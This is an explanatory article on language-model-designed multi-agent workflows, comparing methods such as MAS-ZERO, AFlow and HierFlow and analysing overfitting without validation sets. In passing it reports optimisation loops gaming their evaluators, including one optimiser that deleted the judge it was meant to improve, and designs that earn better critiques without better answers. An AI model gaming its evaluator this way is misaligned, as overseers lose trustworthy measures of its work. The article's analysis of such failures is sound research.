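# Designing multi-agent AI systems by critique and refinement without a validation set, and the risk of overfitting

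## What these loops are, and what they lack without a validation set

A multi-agent AI system is a program that divides a task among several calls to a language model. For example, one call may propose an answer, two others debate it, and a last one check it. People first wrote these programs by hand, but researchers now also use language models to design them. The model writes the program, a computer runs it, a critic comments on the result, and the model writes a revised version. Most of these procedures compare candidate programs on a validation set, a collection of problems with known answers. Some don't use one, so they can run where nobody has the answers, but they lack the usual evidence that a revision was an improvement. With or without a validation set, the main risk is overfitting, which happens when a design comes to suit whatever judged it during the search better than it suits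 its intended task.

### A small example

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. A solver subtracts the 500 multiples of 2 and the 200 multiples of 5 and answers 300. Two debaters argue for and against that answer, and the one against it points out that the solver subtracted the multiples of 10 twice. A checker with a Python interpreter counts the numbers directly and returns 400.

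Each of the four is an agent, meaning a language model given a role, instructions and sometimes tools to carry out part of a task. The same model can fill all four roles. The four make up a multi-agent system because their outputs feed one another. The workflow is the plan that fixes which agents run, in what order and with which prompts. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "an executable organization of multiple steps". Researchers usually write the workflow as code. In *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), every model call is a node with four settings (model, prompt, temperature, output format), and code joins the nodes because it can express loops and conditions such as "if the debaters still disagree after two rounds, run the solver again".

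That last rule never applies when the debaters agree on a question. Yue and colleagues therefore distinguish the reusable template from the structure that a single run uses, and both from the trace, which records what happened in the run and what it cost. The distinction matters for redesign because a critic mostly reads traces, while a revision changes the template.

"Harness" is a broader term than "workflow". *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the prompts, tools, memory, verification routines and control logic through which a model observes a task and acts on it. In the example, the harness includes the checker's Python interpreter, any limit on the number of turns, and any notes kept from one question to the next. *HarnessFlow* (2026) treats the whole harness as one executable program and searches over complete programs.

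The meta-agent is the model that writes and revises the workflow or harness. Given a maths question, it might decide to use a solver, two debaters and a checker, and write the code that runs them, but it does not answer the question itself. In *MAS-ZERO* (2025), Ke, Xu and colleagues describe a maths problem that their meta-agent split into four sub-tasks. It gave the first two to a single line of step-by-step reasoning, sampled five answers to the third, and set up a two-round debate between a "math professor" and a "graduate teacher" for the fourth.

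### The loop in symbols

Write h for a design, x for a task, y for everything a run produces (the final answer and the messages along the way) and c for the critic's judgement. Round k of a design-critique-refine loop then has three steps, starting from some seed design h₁:

- yₖ = run(hₖ, x)
- cₖ = critic(x, hₖ, yₖ)
- hₖ₊₁ = meta-agent(x, hₖ, yₖ, cₖ)

In the example, h₁ might be the solver alone, and y₁ might be its working, with the answer 300. The judgement c₁ might be that the working counts some numbers twice and that nothing checks the total. h₂ would then add the debaters and the checker. Many loops also give the meta-agent the record of earlier rounds.

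The output y is partly random, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. Wang and colleagues therefore write it as a draw from a distribution. If y₁ is wrong and y₂ is right, h₂ is not necessarily the better design, because a second run of h₁ might also have been right.

A labelled problem also has a reference answer or test, g. The loop can then compute R(y, g), which is 1 if the output solves the task and 0 otherwise, and average it over many tasks to get each design's success rate. Without g, the loop has only c. The critic is usually a language model, and often the same one that plays the agents, so it may well share the solver's blind spots. Ke and colleagues used one model for both roles in their main experiments. A model that misses the double subtraction as a solver can miss it again as a critic.

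### What each set of problems is for

A careful study of a search over designs uses three separate sets of problems. The meta-agent sees how designs fail on the search tasks and responds to those failures. Researchers then use a validation set to compare the finished candidates on equal terms and choose one, and a test set only to measure the chosen design. *HarnessFlow* describes the last two steps in their standard form. Its procedure allows N refinement attempts, keeps the harness with the highest average score on the validation problems, and reports that harness's score on a separate test set. The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, and testing the chosen harness on new problems removes that bias.

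Studies differ in how far they use separate data to steer the search, pick the winner and test it. Zhang and colleagues put 20% of each dataset into validation and 80% into testing, ran a blank workflow five times on the validation part, and kept the problems whose scores varied most. They used those problems both to steer the search and to pick its winner. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues split Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, into three parts. *HarnessCompass* (2026) evolves its harness on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. It reports results on those 50, which show how far the optimisation got, and on the other 450, which show whether the result transfers.

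| Study | Steers the search | Picks the winner | Measures the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | the high-variance problems within a 20% share | the same problems | the other 80% |
| Wang and colleagues, transfer experiment | 45 tasks | 10 other tasks | 34 further tasks |
| Ke and colleagues, reasoning questions | the question itself, without its answer | the meta-agent's judgement of the candidate answers | the same 80% share that their rivals faced |

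As the bottom row shows, a loop without a validation set has no independent way to rank candidates, so the critic, or the meta-agent acting as one, has to choose between them. The critic can still steer the loop, because it can comment on a run without knowing the answer. Researchers can still measure performance if they hold labels that the loop never sees.

Ke and colleagues' loop uses no validation set while it runs, but they still needed several hundred labelled problems to show that their method beat others. Practitioners who adopt such a loop because they have no labels usually have no test set either, so they cannot check whether it beats the alternatives on their own task.

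Methods described as label-free also differ in how much of the design process they carry out without labels. *Global Optimization and Inference-Time Region Grafting for Agentic Workflows* (Koh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that swaps parts of a workflow for each input without labels, but the starting workflow was selected by a search on a labelled validation set. *AutoSynth* (Bi, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses no reference data at any stage, but a human expert reviews five to ten sample outputs in each of the first one to three rounds, which takes about half an hour.

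### Why the labels are missing

Some tasks are so new that nobody has labelled data for them. Bi and colleagues, who worked on explanations of mathematical concepts and on lesson plans that cross school subjects, describe this as a cold-start problem, because workflow search needs labelled data to compute its reward. Subjective work would be hard to score even with a dataset, since two good explanations of the same theorem may have little in common and no answer key could list every good one.

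In other cases, the correct answers exist in principle but are too much work to collect. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a project that needed cases with a correct verdict for each step of a decision procedure but did not have enough annotators. Subject-matter experts explained the logic of each step, and the team turned it into code that labelled the historical cases. The agents' success rate was 91.8% with five labelled cases per step and 91.6% with none, so building the system took hardly any labels. The shortage seems to have mattered for training and evaluating the system across all the experiments, which took far more labels than the annotators could supply.

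One-off questions are the extreme case, because someone who asks a system a single hard question has no similar solved questions to tune it on and doesn't already know the answer. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* about repairing a workflow while it is running, when there is no reference answer or graded outcome yet.

Ke and colleagues also criticise validation sets that do exist. They argue that a right-or-wrong score on the final answer reveals little about which part of a system failed, and that a design that wins on validation problems may not generalise. They cite a rival method that chose its design on validation problems from AIME24, a mathematics competition, and then solved none of the 24 test problems with GPT-4o. The warning is fair, but the validation set held only six problems, so the result is more an argument against choosing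 a design on so few problems than against using validation sets.

### From hand-built teams to design during the answer

People designed the first teams of language-model agents. *MetaGPT* (2023) builds the standard operating procedures of software development into its agents, and the survey *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (2024) compares the result to an assembly line with a specific role at each station. The survey also describes two other frameworks from that time, CAMEL, which aims at cooperation among agents with little human steering, and AutoGen, a general toolkit for building applications. According to a comparison in *AutoAgents*, by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), none of these three frameworks generates its own agents, but the AutoAgents system does. In that system, a planner drafts a team and a plan for the task, one observer criticises the choice of team members,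 another criticises the plan, and the planner revises both over several rounds before the team starts work.

Automatic design became a search guided by scores in 2024, when Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had a meta-agent program new agents and tested each on labelled validation questions. Zhang and colleagues followed with a more efficient search over workflows. In May 2025, MAS-ZERO dropped the labels and designed a system for each question while answering it. Ke and colleagues call it the first automatic framework to work only at inference time (while the system is answering). This claim needs a narrower reading, because AutoAgents had already drafted a team for each task and revised it in response to criticism, without using labelled problems. MAS-ZERO adds a procedure that runs each complete design, gives the intermediate outputs to the critic, redesigns,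 and finally chooses among all the answers it has collected. Methods from 2026 redesign on a smaller scale. Koh and colleagues replace single regions of a workflow, and Guo and colleagues pause at a faulty step, repair it and continue.

### What a design can fit too closely

These loops can overfit to the critic, the search tasks, or the benchmarks that their human developers used while building them.

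A design overfits to its critic when it gets better judgements without doing better work. If the critic in the maths example favours long and confident justifications, the meta-agent can get better judgements by adding debaters, and the system will still answer 300, with a longer justification. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one language model rated software code while a second rewrote the first one's instructions and kept whichever version scored best. In an early prototype, the optimiser "improved the judge by deleting it". The judge had nothing left to grade against and returned loose prose without any ratings, even though every component had worked as specified. More rounds do not average such errors out, because the search keeps the versions that score higher because of them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes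 more generally that a loop can get no better than the signal that stands in for human judgement.

A loop can overfit its search tasks in two ways. First, when it scores many designs on the same few problems, the winner probably owes part of its score to luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that the winning score overstated the final program's true performance by 13 to 20 points when the loop reused a set of 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256 items. Second, the loop can tailor a design to those problems. For example, a prompt that reminds the solver to add back the multiples of 10 helps it answer the example question but almost no others.

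Developers' knowledge of their benchmarks shapes the loop before it runs. They choose the meta-agent's building blocks, number of rounds and prompts, and they tend to do so after looking at results. Ke and colleagues say preliminary experiments led them to forbid their meta-agent from inventing new kinds of agent. Koh and colleagues exclude retrieval steps from maths and coding tasks in advance, because an irrelevant step might score well by chance on a small validation set. Both choices are sensible, but they put human knowledge of the problems into the loop. Developers can also bring in much more information about a benchmark. Agentic Harness Engineering, a system that evolves harnesses, includes a component that fetches outside harnesses other people had already tuned to the benchmark under evaluation. Wang and colleagues switched this component off so that any gain would come from the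 loop itself. They also raise the possibility that the underlying models had been trained specifically for Terminal-Bench, which no change to the loop could undo.

Dropping the validation set can help only with the search tasks. A loop that uses no labels cannot select a design for its lucky score on labelled problems. If the loop makes a new design for every question, tailoring does no harm either, because each design is used only for its own question. That protection ends when designs are reused. Koh and colleagues store the configurations that won on earlier inputs and reuse them on inputs of a similar type, which can carry over quirks of the earlier inputs. A loop that builds one harness for a whole family of tasks can also tailor it to the search tasks without labels, because the meta-agent still reads what happened on those tasks and can write hints about them into the prompts.

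The critic has more influence when there are no labels, because no score on labelled data can overrule a flattering critique. The same kind of judgement often both guides the revisions and selects the result. The developers have as much influence as before. If they tried several versions of a prompt on a benchmark and kept the one that scored highest, that benchmark was their validation set, and the loop uses the prompt they chose even though it never reads a label itself.

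## Running the loop on a single problem

MAS-ZERO, which designs a team for each question while answering it, is a convenient example because its paper prints the prompts and the code of the building blocks. *Meta-Design Matters* (Ke, Xu and colleagues, 2025), another version of the same paper, calls the system SELF-MAS. The system first tries four standard ways of answering the question. It then designs, runs and criticises a workflow for that question over five rounds. The meta-agent picks one of the nine resulting candidate answers.

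### The four building blocks

Chain of thought is a single call in which the model reasons step by step and then answers. The call runs at temperature 0, where the model chooses the most probable next word, so the output barely changes from run to run.

Self-consistency makes several such calls at temperature 0.5, which varies the reasoning, and returns the most common answer. The published code compares answers as text, so "1/2" and "0.5" would count as different answers.

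Debate gives the question to several agents with different roles. Each answers alone in the first round. In later rounds each agent reads the others' reasoning and updates its own answer, and a final agent reads the last round and decides. Each agent is prompted to treat the others' opinions "as additional advice", so the agents don't have to argue against each other, despite the name.

Self-refine alternates between an agent that answers and a critic that looks for mistakes. The critic may approve an answer only if it is absolutely sure the answer is correct. Otherwise the first agent receives the feedback along with the earlier attempts and tries again, until the critic approves or the rounds run out.

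Each of the four blocks first answers the whole question on its own. These answers stay among the candidates, so a poor redesign later cannot erase a good simple answer.

### From question to workflow

The meta-agent then receives the question and the code of the four blocks. It first splits the question into sub-tasks. Each sub-task must build on the results of earlier ones, and the last must produce the final answer.

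The meta-agent's second job is to assign blocks to each sub-task. A sub-task can get one block, a chain of blocks (such as chain of thought followed by self-refine) or several blocks working in parallel on the same input. The meta-agent can also change a block's instructions, temperature or number of rounds. It may not invent new kinds of block, because Ke and colleagues wanted successive designs to stay similar enough to improve on one another.

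The meta-agent writes the result as a program. A template supplies most of the code, and the meta-agent fills in one function. Automatic checks look for syntax errors and inconsistent fields before the program runs.

The design prompt also forbids the meta-agent from solving the problem itself or leaking the expected answer into the sub-tasks. This rule is hard to apply strictly, since a good sub-task specifies what the agent should look for. In one of the paper's examples, the fifth design improved on the first partly because its sub-tasks contained useful hints. Some of the benefit of redesign may therefore come from the meta-agent reasoning about the problem and passing on its ideas, rather than from how the agents are arranged.

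### The critique

Running the program produces a candidate answer and a record of the inputs and outputs of every sub-task and agent. The meta-agent reads this record and judges the design on two criteria.

Solvability means that the assigned blocks can solve each sub-task. If an agent returns a fixed marker that means "too hard", the meta-agent should split that sub-task further. If an agent returns an answer that looks wrong, the meta-agent has to decide whether the sub-task is still too big or the block is at fault because of a poor instruction, an unsuitable temperature or the wrong combination of agents. The next design changes whatever was to blame and leaves the solved sub-tasks alone.

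Completeness means that the sub-tasks together use all the necessary information in the question. Any one sub-task can leave out most of it, as long as every critical fact appears in at least one.

Neither criterion involves grading the final answer, although the critique prompt includes it. Both depend on the model detecting its own errors, which Ke and colleagues acknowledge models may do imperfectly.

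The design, its intermediate outputs and the feedback all go into an "experience library", which the meta-agent reads in later rounds. In outline, the procedure is:

```
answers = []
for block in [chain_of_thought, self_consistency, debate, self_refine]:
    answers.add(run(block, question))

library = []
design = meta_agent.design(question, blocks)

repeat 5 times:
    answer, record = run(design, question)
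    answers.add(answer)
    feedback = meta_agent.critique(question, design, record, library)
    library.add(design, record, feedback)
    design = meta_agent.revise(question, blocks, library)

return meta_agent.select(question, answers)
```

The real implementation merges the critique and the revision into a single step. In both the paper's pseudocode and this outline, the revision after the fifth run is wasted because the loop ends before the new design can run.

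### Two rounds on a geometry problem

In the illustrative run below, the first mistake and the final choice of blocks follow examples in the paper. The other details are made up.

A convex hexagon has six equal sides, and its opposite sides are parallel. Extending every second side produces a triangle with sides of 200, 240 and 300. How long is each side of the hexagon?

The chain-of-thought block treats the perimeters of the triangle and the hexagon as equal without justification. It divides 740 by 6 and outputs about 123.3.

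In round one, the meta-agent creates two sub-tasks. The first uses chain of thought to find how the hexagon's sides relate to the triangle's, and the second uses self-consistency to calculate the length from that relation. The first sub-task repeats the mistake about the perimeters. All five samples in the second agree on 123.3 because they start from the same false relation, so their agreement isn't evidence that the relation is right.

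The critique finds a problem under each criterion. The first sub-task isn't solved, because its output states a relation without deriving it. The sub-task is probably too vague. The design is incomplete, because neither sub-task mentions that opposite sides are parallel.

In round two, the meta-agent splits the problem into four sub-tasks. The new ones concern the three small triangles in the corners of the large triangle, outside the hexagon.

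| Sub-task | Block | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Use the parallel sides to compare the corner triangles with the large triangle | Chain of thought | All have the same shape as the large triangle |
| Call the hexagon's side s and find the scale of each corner triangle | Chain of thought | s/200, s/240 and s/300 |
| Write the side of length 300 as a sum of three pieces and solve for s | Self-consistency, five samples | 1.5s + 1.25s + s = 300, so s = 80 |
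| Check the result on the other two sides and give the answer | Debate, two agents and two rounds | 80 |

The pieces in the third row are one side of the hexagon and one side of the corner triangle at each end. The two corner triangle sides have lengths 300 × s/200 and 300 × s/240. The other two sides of the large triangle give 2.5s = 200 and 3s = 240, and both equations also give s = 80, so the answer is correct.

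The second design fixes both faults, but it contains a large hint. A sub-task that mentions corner triangles and their shape already includes most of the insight needed to solve the problem.

The loop also takes a fairly large number of model calls. One run of one design takes 12 calls, with one for each of the two chains of thought, five for self-consistency, four for the debate, and one for the final decision. Five designs of that size would need 60 calls, not counting those for the initial blocks and the meta-agent's own work.

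The paper's hexagon example went less smoothly, and the decomposition was still vague after the first round. Ke and colleagues compare the first and fifth rounds of such a case on their project page and call it a "MAS" moment, in which the system succeeds in a way they had not anticipated. These successes were hand-picked, so they show that redesign can work but not how often it does.

### Removing parts of the loop

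Ke and colleagues tested the parts by removing or changing them one at a time. The table gives results with GPT-4o, averaging the accuracies on AIME24 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full loop | 41.97 |
| Without the evolving step (the rounds of redesign) | 34.37 |
| Without the structured critique | 33.59 |
| Without decomposition into sub-tasks | 33.01 |
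| With an ensemble of critiques | 31.77 |
| Without the initial blocks | 30.46 |

The version without the structured critique still criticises its designs, but its prompt doesn't mention solvability or completeness. The version without decomposition still designs a workflow, but for the whole question.

Every change lowered the average by at least 7.6 points, so the full combination seems to matter. The order of the five weaker versions means much less, because their averages all lie within four points of one another. The average gives both benchmarks equal weight, so one of AIME24's 24 test questions moves it by about two points.

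The separate scores are more informative. Removing decomposition lowered accuracy on AIME24 from 33.33% to 20.83%, a difference of three questions, and on GPQA from 50.60% to 45.18%. Removing the two criteria lowered AIME24 to 25.00% and GPQA to 42.17%. Both reduced versions did worse on GPQA than a single chain of thought, which scored 45.78%. On SWE-Bench-Lite, a set of software repair tasks, either change lowered the score by only two to three points, from 25.83%. The benefit of a structured design process seems to depend a good deal on the kind of task.

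The first ablation comes closest to measuring what redesign adds, but removing the five rounds also removes five of the nine candidate answers. That leaves fewer chances to find a correct answer, even if redesign never improves the designs. The 7.6-point difference therefore combines the effect of redesign with the effect of having more candidates. The ablation that removes the initial blocks has the same problem, because those blocks supply the other four candidates.

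The meta-agent also has to be a capable model. Ke and colleagues found that small models could not fill the role, which involves dividing up a problem, writing working code, reading long records and tracing an error to its source. The smallest model in the main experiments, Qwen2.5-32B, could not be used for the software tasks because they didn't fit in its context window of 32,000 tokens.

The main experiments use one model in both roles, so they cannot show whether the designer or the workers benefit more from a strong model. Ke and colleagues also tried mixed pairings of GPT-4o and o3-mini, a model trained for reasoning, with one as the meta-agent and the other running the agents. Anyone who wants to save money by pairing a strong designer with cheaper workers needs this kind of test.

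### HierFlow: a search inside each sub-task

Later systems change different parts of this loop, and some reintroduce a training phase. *MAS²*, for example, first trains three meta-agents, which then generate, implement and repair a system in response to the task. Two other systems from 2026 need neither training nor a search that uses labelled data.

Like MAS-ZERO, *HierFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a new workflow for every question. MAS-ZERO runs a complete design before criticising it, while HierFlow evaluates the plan before running anything and then tries several programs for individual sub-tasks.

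The system starts by drafting three plans. Each plan is a graph whose nodes are sub-tasks and whose arrows show which sub-tasks need the results of others. A language model scores each graph from 0 to 10 on how well it covers the question, whether its dependencies make sense and how easy it will be to execute and revise. A fourth term measures how unevenly the arrows are spread over the nodes. The printed formula adds this term to the score that the system maximises, which would reward uneven plans, so the plus sign is presumably a mistake.

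HierFlow then works through the best plan layer by layer. For each sub-task, it makes one direct attempt and can then search for a better program. In that search, a model proposes variations on earlier programs, a sandbox runs them, and a model scores the ones that work. If a program needs inputs that don't exist yet, HierFlow uses another prompt to make up some in the right format.

Searching every sub-task would be expensive, so a gate decides where to search. It calculates

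Z = S × U, where S = log(27 − M)

and starts a search if Z is above 4. The number 27 comes from the maximum depth and branching of the search (3³), and M is the number of programs tried so far. U measures how uncertain the evaluating model was, word by word, when it wrote its reasons for a score. Every new sub-task has the same S, because only the direct attempt exists at that point. The first decision to search therefore depends entirely on U.

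Li and colleagues tested the gate by forcing a search on every sub-task. The search improved 15% of sub-tasks with low Z, 38% with medium Z and 63% with high Z. This suggests that the gate directs effort to sub-tasks that a search is more likely to improve. But sub-tasks have no answer key, so "improved" probably means that the evaluator gave a higher score.

Failures can also change the plan. If at least half of the programs for a sub-task fail to run, or if the scores of the working ones vary too much, a model drafts three revised graphs and HierFlow adopts the best one, keeping the finished sub-tasks where it can. This trigger is more mechanical than MAS-ZERO's critique because detecting a crash requires no judgement. But a program can run without crashing and still return a wrong answer, and then HierFlow, like MAS-ZERO, depends on a model's opinion.

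Li and colleagues compared the evaluator's decisions to accept or reject a sub-task's program with whether the final answer was correct. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the decisions matched the correctness of the answer in 85.8% of cases, and in 81.6% of cases with invented inputs. HierFlow answered 53.7% of these problems correctly, so an evaluator that accepted everything would probably match a little over half the time.

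They also removed parts of the system, using GPT-4o-mini on 486 MATH problems:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 53.70 | $0.020 |
| No gate, so every sub-task gets a search | 55.14 | $0.027 |
| No plan, so one search covers the whole question | 51.23 | $0.036 |
| Plan stays fixed after the first draft | 50.62 | $0.013 |
| No search inside sub-tasks | 48.77 | $0.006 |

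Searching within sub-tasks made the largest difference, about 24 problems, compared with about 15 for revising the plan. Splitting the question up also reduced the work of searching, because each search had less to cover. Li and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink when sub-tasks depend heavily on one another, since changing one forces the system to repeat others.

HierFlow has no training phase and does not use the labelled share of the data that its rivals train or search on, but its developers did use labels to configure it. They chose the gate's threshold of 4 from a curve of accuracy against cost on MATH. The curve seems to come from the same problems as the reported test result, because the accuracy at that threshold matches it. Choosing the threshold this way probably did little to inflate the accuracy, since they passed over a more accurate setting to save money. But they chose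 it for its trade-off between accuracy and cost, which weakens the claim that HierFlow offers a good trade-off on MATH. The other four benchmarks are a fairer test of the setting.

### Meta-Agent: checking the team before it starts

*Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) moves most of the loop to an earlier stage. The system reads a description of a kind of task, such as "complete Python functions", and builds one team of agents for all questions of that kind. In this approach, called task-level design, the critic has to judge the agents before it has seen them answer a real question.

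A planner first divides the work among a few agents. Each agent gets a contract that specifies its inputs and outputs, and a list of what it must and must not do. For the Python task, the planner created four agents that analyse the specification, choose an algorithm, write the code and check it. The system then searches the web for relevant knowledge and writes a program for each agent.

The checks have two parts. Ordinary code tests whether the program is well formed and can start. After that, a model simulates the agent on typical inputs and judges whether it would keep to its contract. The type of failure determines what happens next:

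- If the agent doesn't follow its specification, the system rewrites the agent.
- If it lacks knowledge or has the wrong information, the system repeats the web research.
- If the contract itself is faulty, the system revises the plan.

The system keeps checking while the team works. Suppose a function should test whether a distance is less than a threshold, but the code tests whether it is less than or equal to the threshold. If the first agent noted the strict inequality and the coder ignored it, only the coder tries again. If the first agent never mentioned it, that agent has to repeat its work first. The system redesigns part of the team only if none of the existing agents could plausibly fix the problem. MAS-ZERO makes a similar distinction between a bad block and a bad decomposition, but acts on it only after the whole workflow has finished.

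One published record shows the limits of this approach. The system was building a team to solve competition maths and had to write an agent that classifies problems without solving them. The checker rejected the first version because its instructions told it to solve the problems. It rejected the second because of how it defined its search tool, and the third, the last allowed, because it still contained instructions to solve problems. Xu and Tai rightly present this as evidence that the checker can detect confused roles. But a loop also needs a model that can act on the criticism, since here the fault remained after three rounds of checking, which took eight minutes in all.

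In their ablation on DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, the full system scored 82.7. The score fell to 80.3 without the initial task analysis, 79.2 without planning, 77.2 without web research and 75.6 without verification. A single call with plain chain of thought scored 78.5, so the system did worse than a single call when verification was removed, as MAS-ZERO did on GPQA. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

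The system's web research complicates the claim that it needs no task data. Xu and Tai do not use labelled problems to search over designs, but when their system analysed the Python task, it searched the web for typical examples and found one in the repository for HumanEval, a benchmark on which they tested it. Another example was a HumanEval function that the paper later uses to demonstrate the finished team. For the reading task, the system cited the DROP benchmark's own web page.

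A few such examples may not change the scores much, and the records don't show the system copying any solutions. Still, the reported advantage over AFlow on HumanEval is only 1.3 points, or about two problems. The advantage on MATH is much larger (13.4 points), but the plan for MATH gave two of the four agents a web search tool, even though the task description ruled out tools. Solutions to competition problems are easy to find online, so searches could account for part of that gain. A fair test would block the benchmark's own pages and any sites that publish its solutions, both while the system builds the team and while the team answers.

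## Deciding whether to design per problem, per task family, or not at all

Besides per-problem design, as in MAS-ZERO and HierFlow, and task-level design, as in Xu and Tai's system, developers can train a model in advance to write workflows, or skip the design step and use a single agent. These options differ in when they cost money and whether they need labelled problems.

| Option | Labels needed to build it | Cost before the first question | Cost of each question |
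|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | Almost none | One agent's work |
| Task-level design by search | Dozens to hundreds | Running every candidate on the labelled problems | Running the chosen workflow |
| Per-problem design without training | None | Almost none | Designing, running and redesigning |
| Trained per-problem designer | Around a hundred to over a thousand | Producing training data and training the model | Writing and running a workflow |

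The search can be cheap. Running *AFlow* with its recommended settings cost one team about $44, according to *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025). *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes 1,701 completed AFlow searches on puzzles that cost about $4,454 in total, or $2.60 each. Labels can easily cost more than the search if an expert has to write them.

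### How ADAS and AFlow search for one workflow

Hu and colleagues keep an archive of every design tried so far, together with its score. Later papers call their method ADAS, after the title of the paper. It works as follows:

1. The archive starts with known designs, such as chain of thought and self-refine.
2. The meta-agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes it as a Python function. It then reviews the design twice to make sure it is new.
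3. The computer runs the design on validation problems. If the code crashes, the meta-agent gets up to five attempts to repair it.
4. The design and its score go into the archive, and the loop returns to step 2.

The search ran for 25 or 30 rounds, with GPT-4 writing the designs and GPT-3.5 running them. On the reading test DROP, the best design scored 79.4, compared with 65.8 for the best hand-made one. On MGSM, a set of maths word problems in several languages, the best design scored 53.4 and the best hand-made one 39.0. The gains on general knowledge and science questions were only three to four points, and each score had a margin of error of about three points.

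AFlow arranges its designs in a tree. Each node is a complete workflow, and each child is its parent with one change. To decide which workflow to change next, Zhang and colleagues draw at random from the best designs and the blank starting template. With n candidates and scores s, candidate i has the probability

P(i) = 0.2/n + 0.8 × exp(0.4(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(0.4(sⱼ − s_max))

The 0.2/n term gives every candidate some chance, and the rest of the formula favours high scores. If the scores are percentages and three candidates have 60, 58 and 50, their chances are about 61%, 31% and 8%.

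A model then edits the chosen workflow's code or prompts, using a record of which earlier edits to that workflow helped and logs of its answers alongside the correct ones. AFlow runs the new version five times on the validation problems and records the average score. It stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best scores stop improving. In one search on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, round 14 added a step that rephrased the question. The step overemphasized discounts and lowered accuracy, but the tree still contained better workflows.

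With GPT-4o-mini running the agents, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 76.0 for self-consistency, 72.8 for a single direct call and 67.2 for ADAS. So even a search with labels can produce a workflow that scores lower than a single direct call.

### Whether the meta-agent learns from earlier designs

Hu and colleagues describe how their best design for a set of grid puzzles combined ideas from several rounds. The meta-agent plausibly learned from the archive, but they had no control to test this. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) added a control by running a loop like ADAS for 30 rounds and varying which designs the meta-agent could see. The table gives the test scores of the designs that did best on the training problems, averaged over three runs.

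| Designs shown to the meta-agent | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search (best starting design) | 64.8 | 38.4 | 62.8 | 30.0 | 49.0 |
| All earlier designs, as in ADAS | 71.9 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 29.7 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting designs | 72.6 | 51.8 | 67.8 | 31.3 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 73.2 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 28.5 | 55.2 |

Showing the meta-agent all its previous work did worse than showing it none. Most of the difference in the averages comes from MGSM, where results also varied a lot between runs, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. El and colleagues favour showing the seven best designs. That version was slightly ahead on the training problems (60.3 against 60.0) but slightly behind on the test problems, as the table shows.

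A meta-agent that sees only the starting designs writes 30 separate designs without refining any of them, and the loop then uses labels to choose a good one. This is a problem for loops without labels, which can't make that choice as easily. The result may not apply to every loop, because AFlow shows its model the history of one workflow rather than the whole archive, and MAS-ZERO's library covers only attempts at the current question.

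### Training the designer in advance

In *FlowReasoner*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to design a workflow for each programming problem. They had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, write and revise workflows, then fine-tuned much smaller models on about 1,400 of the resulting records. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how many tests the code passed and on the complexity and variety of the workflows.

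Even after training, FlowReasoner writes a workflow for each new problem, runs it and revises it over ten rounds, using the share of test cases passed as feedback. This avoids a search over a task family but requires tests for every problem. The paper is limited to programming because tests are available there. MAS-ZERO has only a model's critique to guide its revisions.

The larger FlowReasoner model scored 81.9% across three programming benchmarks, compared with 75.6% for AFlow and 71.4% for the model o1-mini on its own. But the FlowReasoner workflows ran on o1-mini, while AFlow's seem to have run on the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. Gao and colleagues also tried FlowReasoner with GPT-4o-mini:

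| Workflow | BigCodeBench | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowReasoner with GPT-4o-mini | 59.75 | 94.52 | 82.27 |
| AFlow | 59.83 | 94.15 | 82.40 |

AFlow's scores on the last two benchmarks are close to those Zhang and colleagues obtained with GPT-4o-mini, which supports the idea that the AFlow results come from that model. If so, a fixed workflow did as well as a trained designer that had ten rounds of test feedback on each problem.

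A trained component can also change the team during a task. *EvoMAS* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) trains one to choose from seven ready-made agents at each stage of a long research task. It averaged 65% on four sets of tasks, compared with 30% for GPT-4o alone and 22% for AFlow. This result is promising but very uncertain, because the spacing between scores implies that each set had only about 9 to 14 tasks.

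### Five runs of one workflow, or a new workflow each time

ScoreFlow, another trained designer, learns from comparisons between better and worse workflows. In *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared it with AFlow's best workflow, five runs of that workflow, and AFlow's five best workflows. For each group of five, they measured average accuracy and coverage, which is the share of questions that at least one of the five answered correctly.

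| Measure (%) | DROP | HumanEval | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best workflow, accuracy | 90.30 | 99.24 | 96.58 | 82.92 |
| Top five, average accuracy | 89.81 | 98.17 | 95.89 | 79.84 |
| Top five, coverage | 93.87 | 100.00 | 97.35 | 87.04 |
| Five runs of the best, average accuracy | 90.04 | 97.82 | 96.17 | 82.81 |
| Five runs of the best, coverage | 92.45 | 99.24 | 96.87 | 83.39 |
| ScoreFlow, accuracy | 91.48 | 98.91 | 97.79 | 84.35 |

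Wang and colleagues point out that the coverage of five repeated runs is close to ScoreFlow's accuracy. They conclude that random variation between runs could explain much of the gain from per-problem design, and that a small pool of reusable workflows could provide most of the rest.

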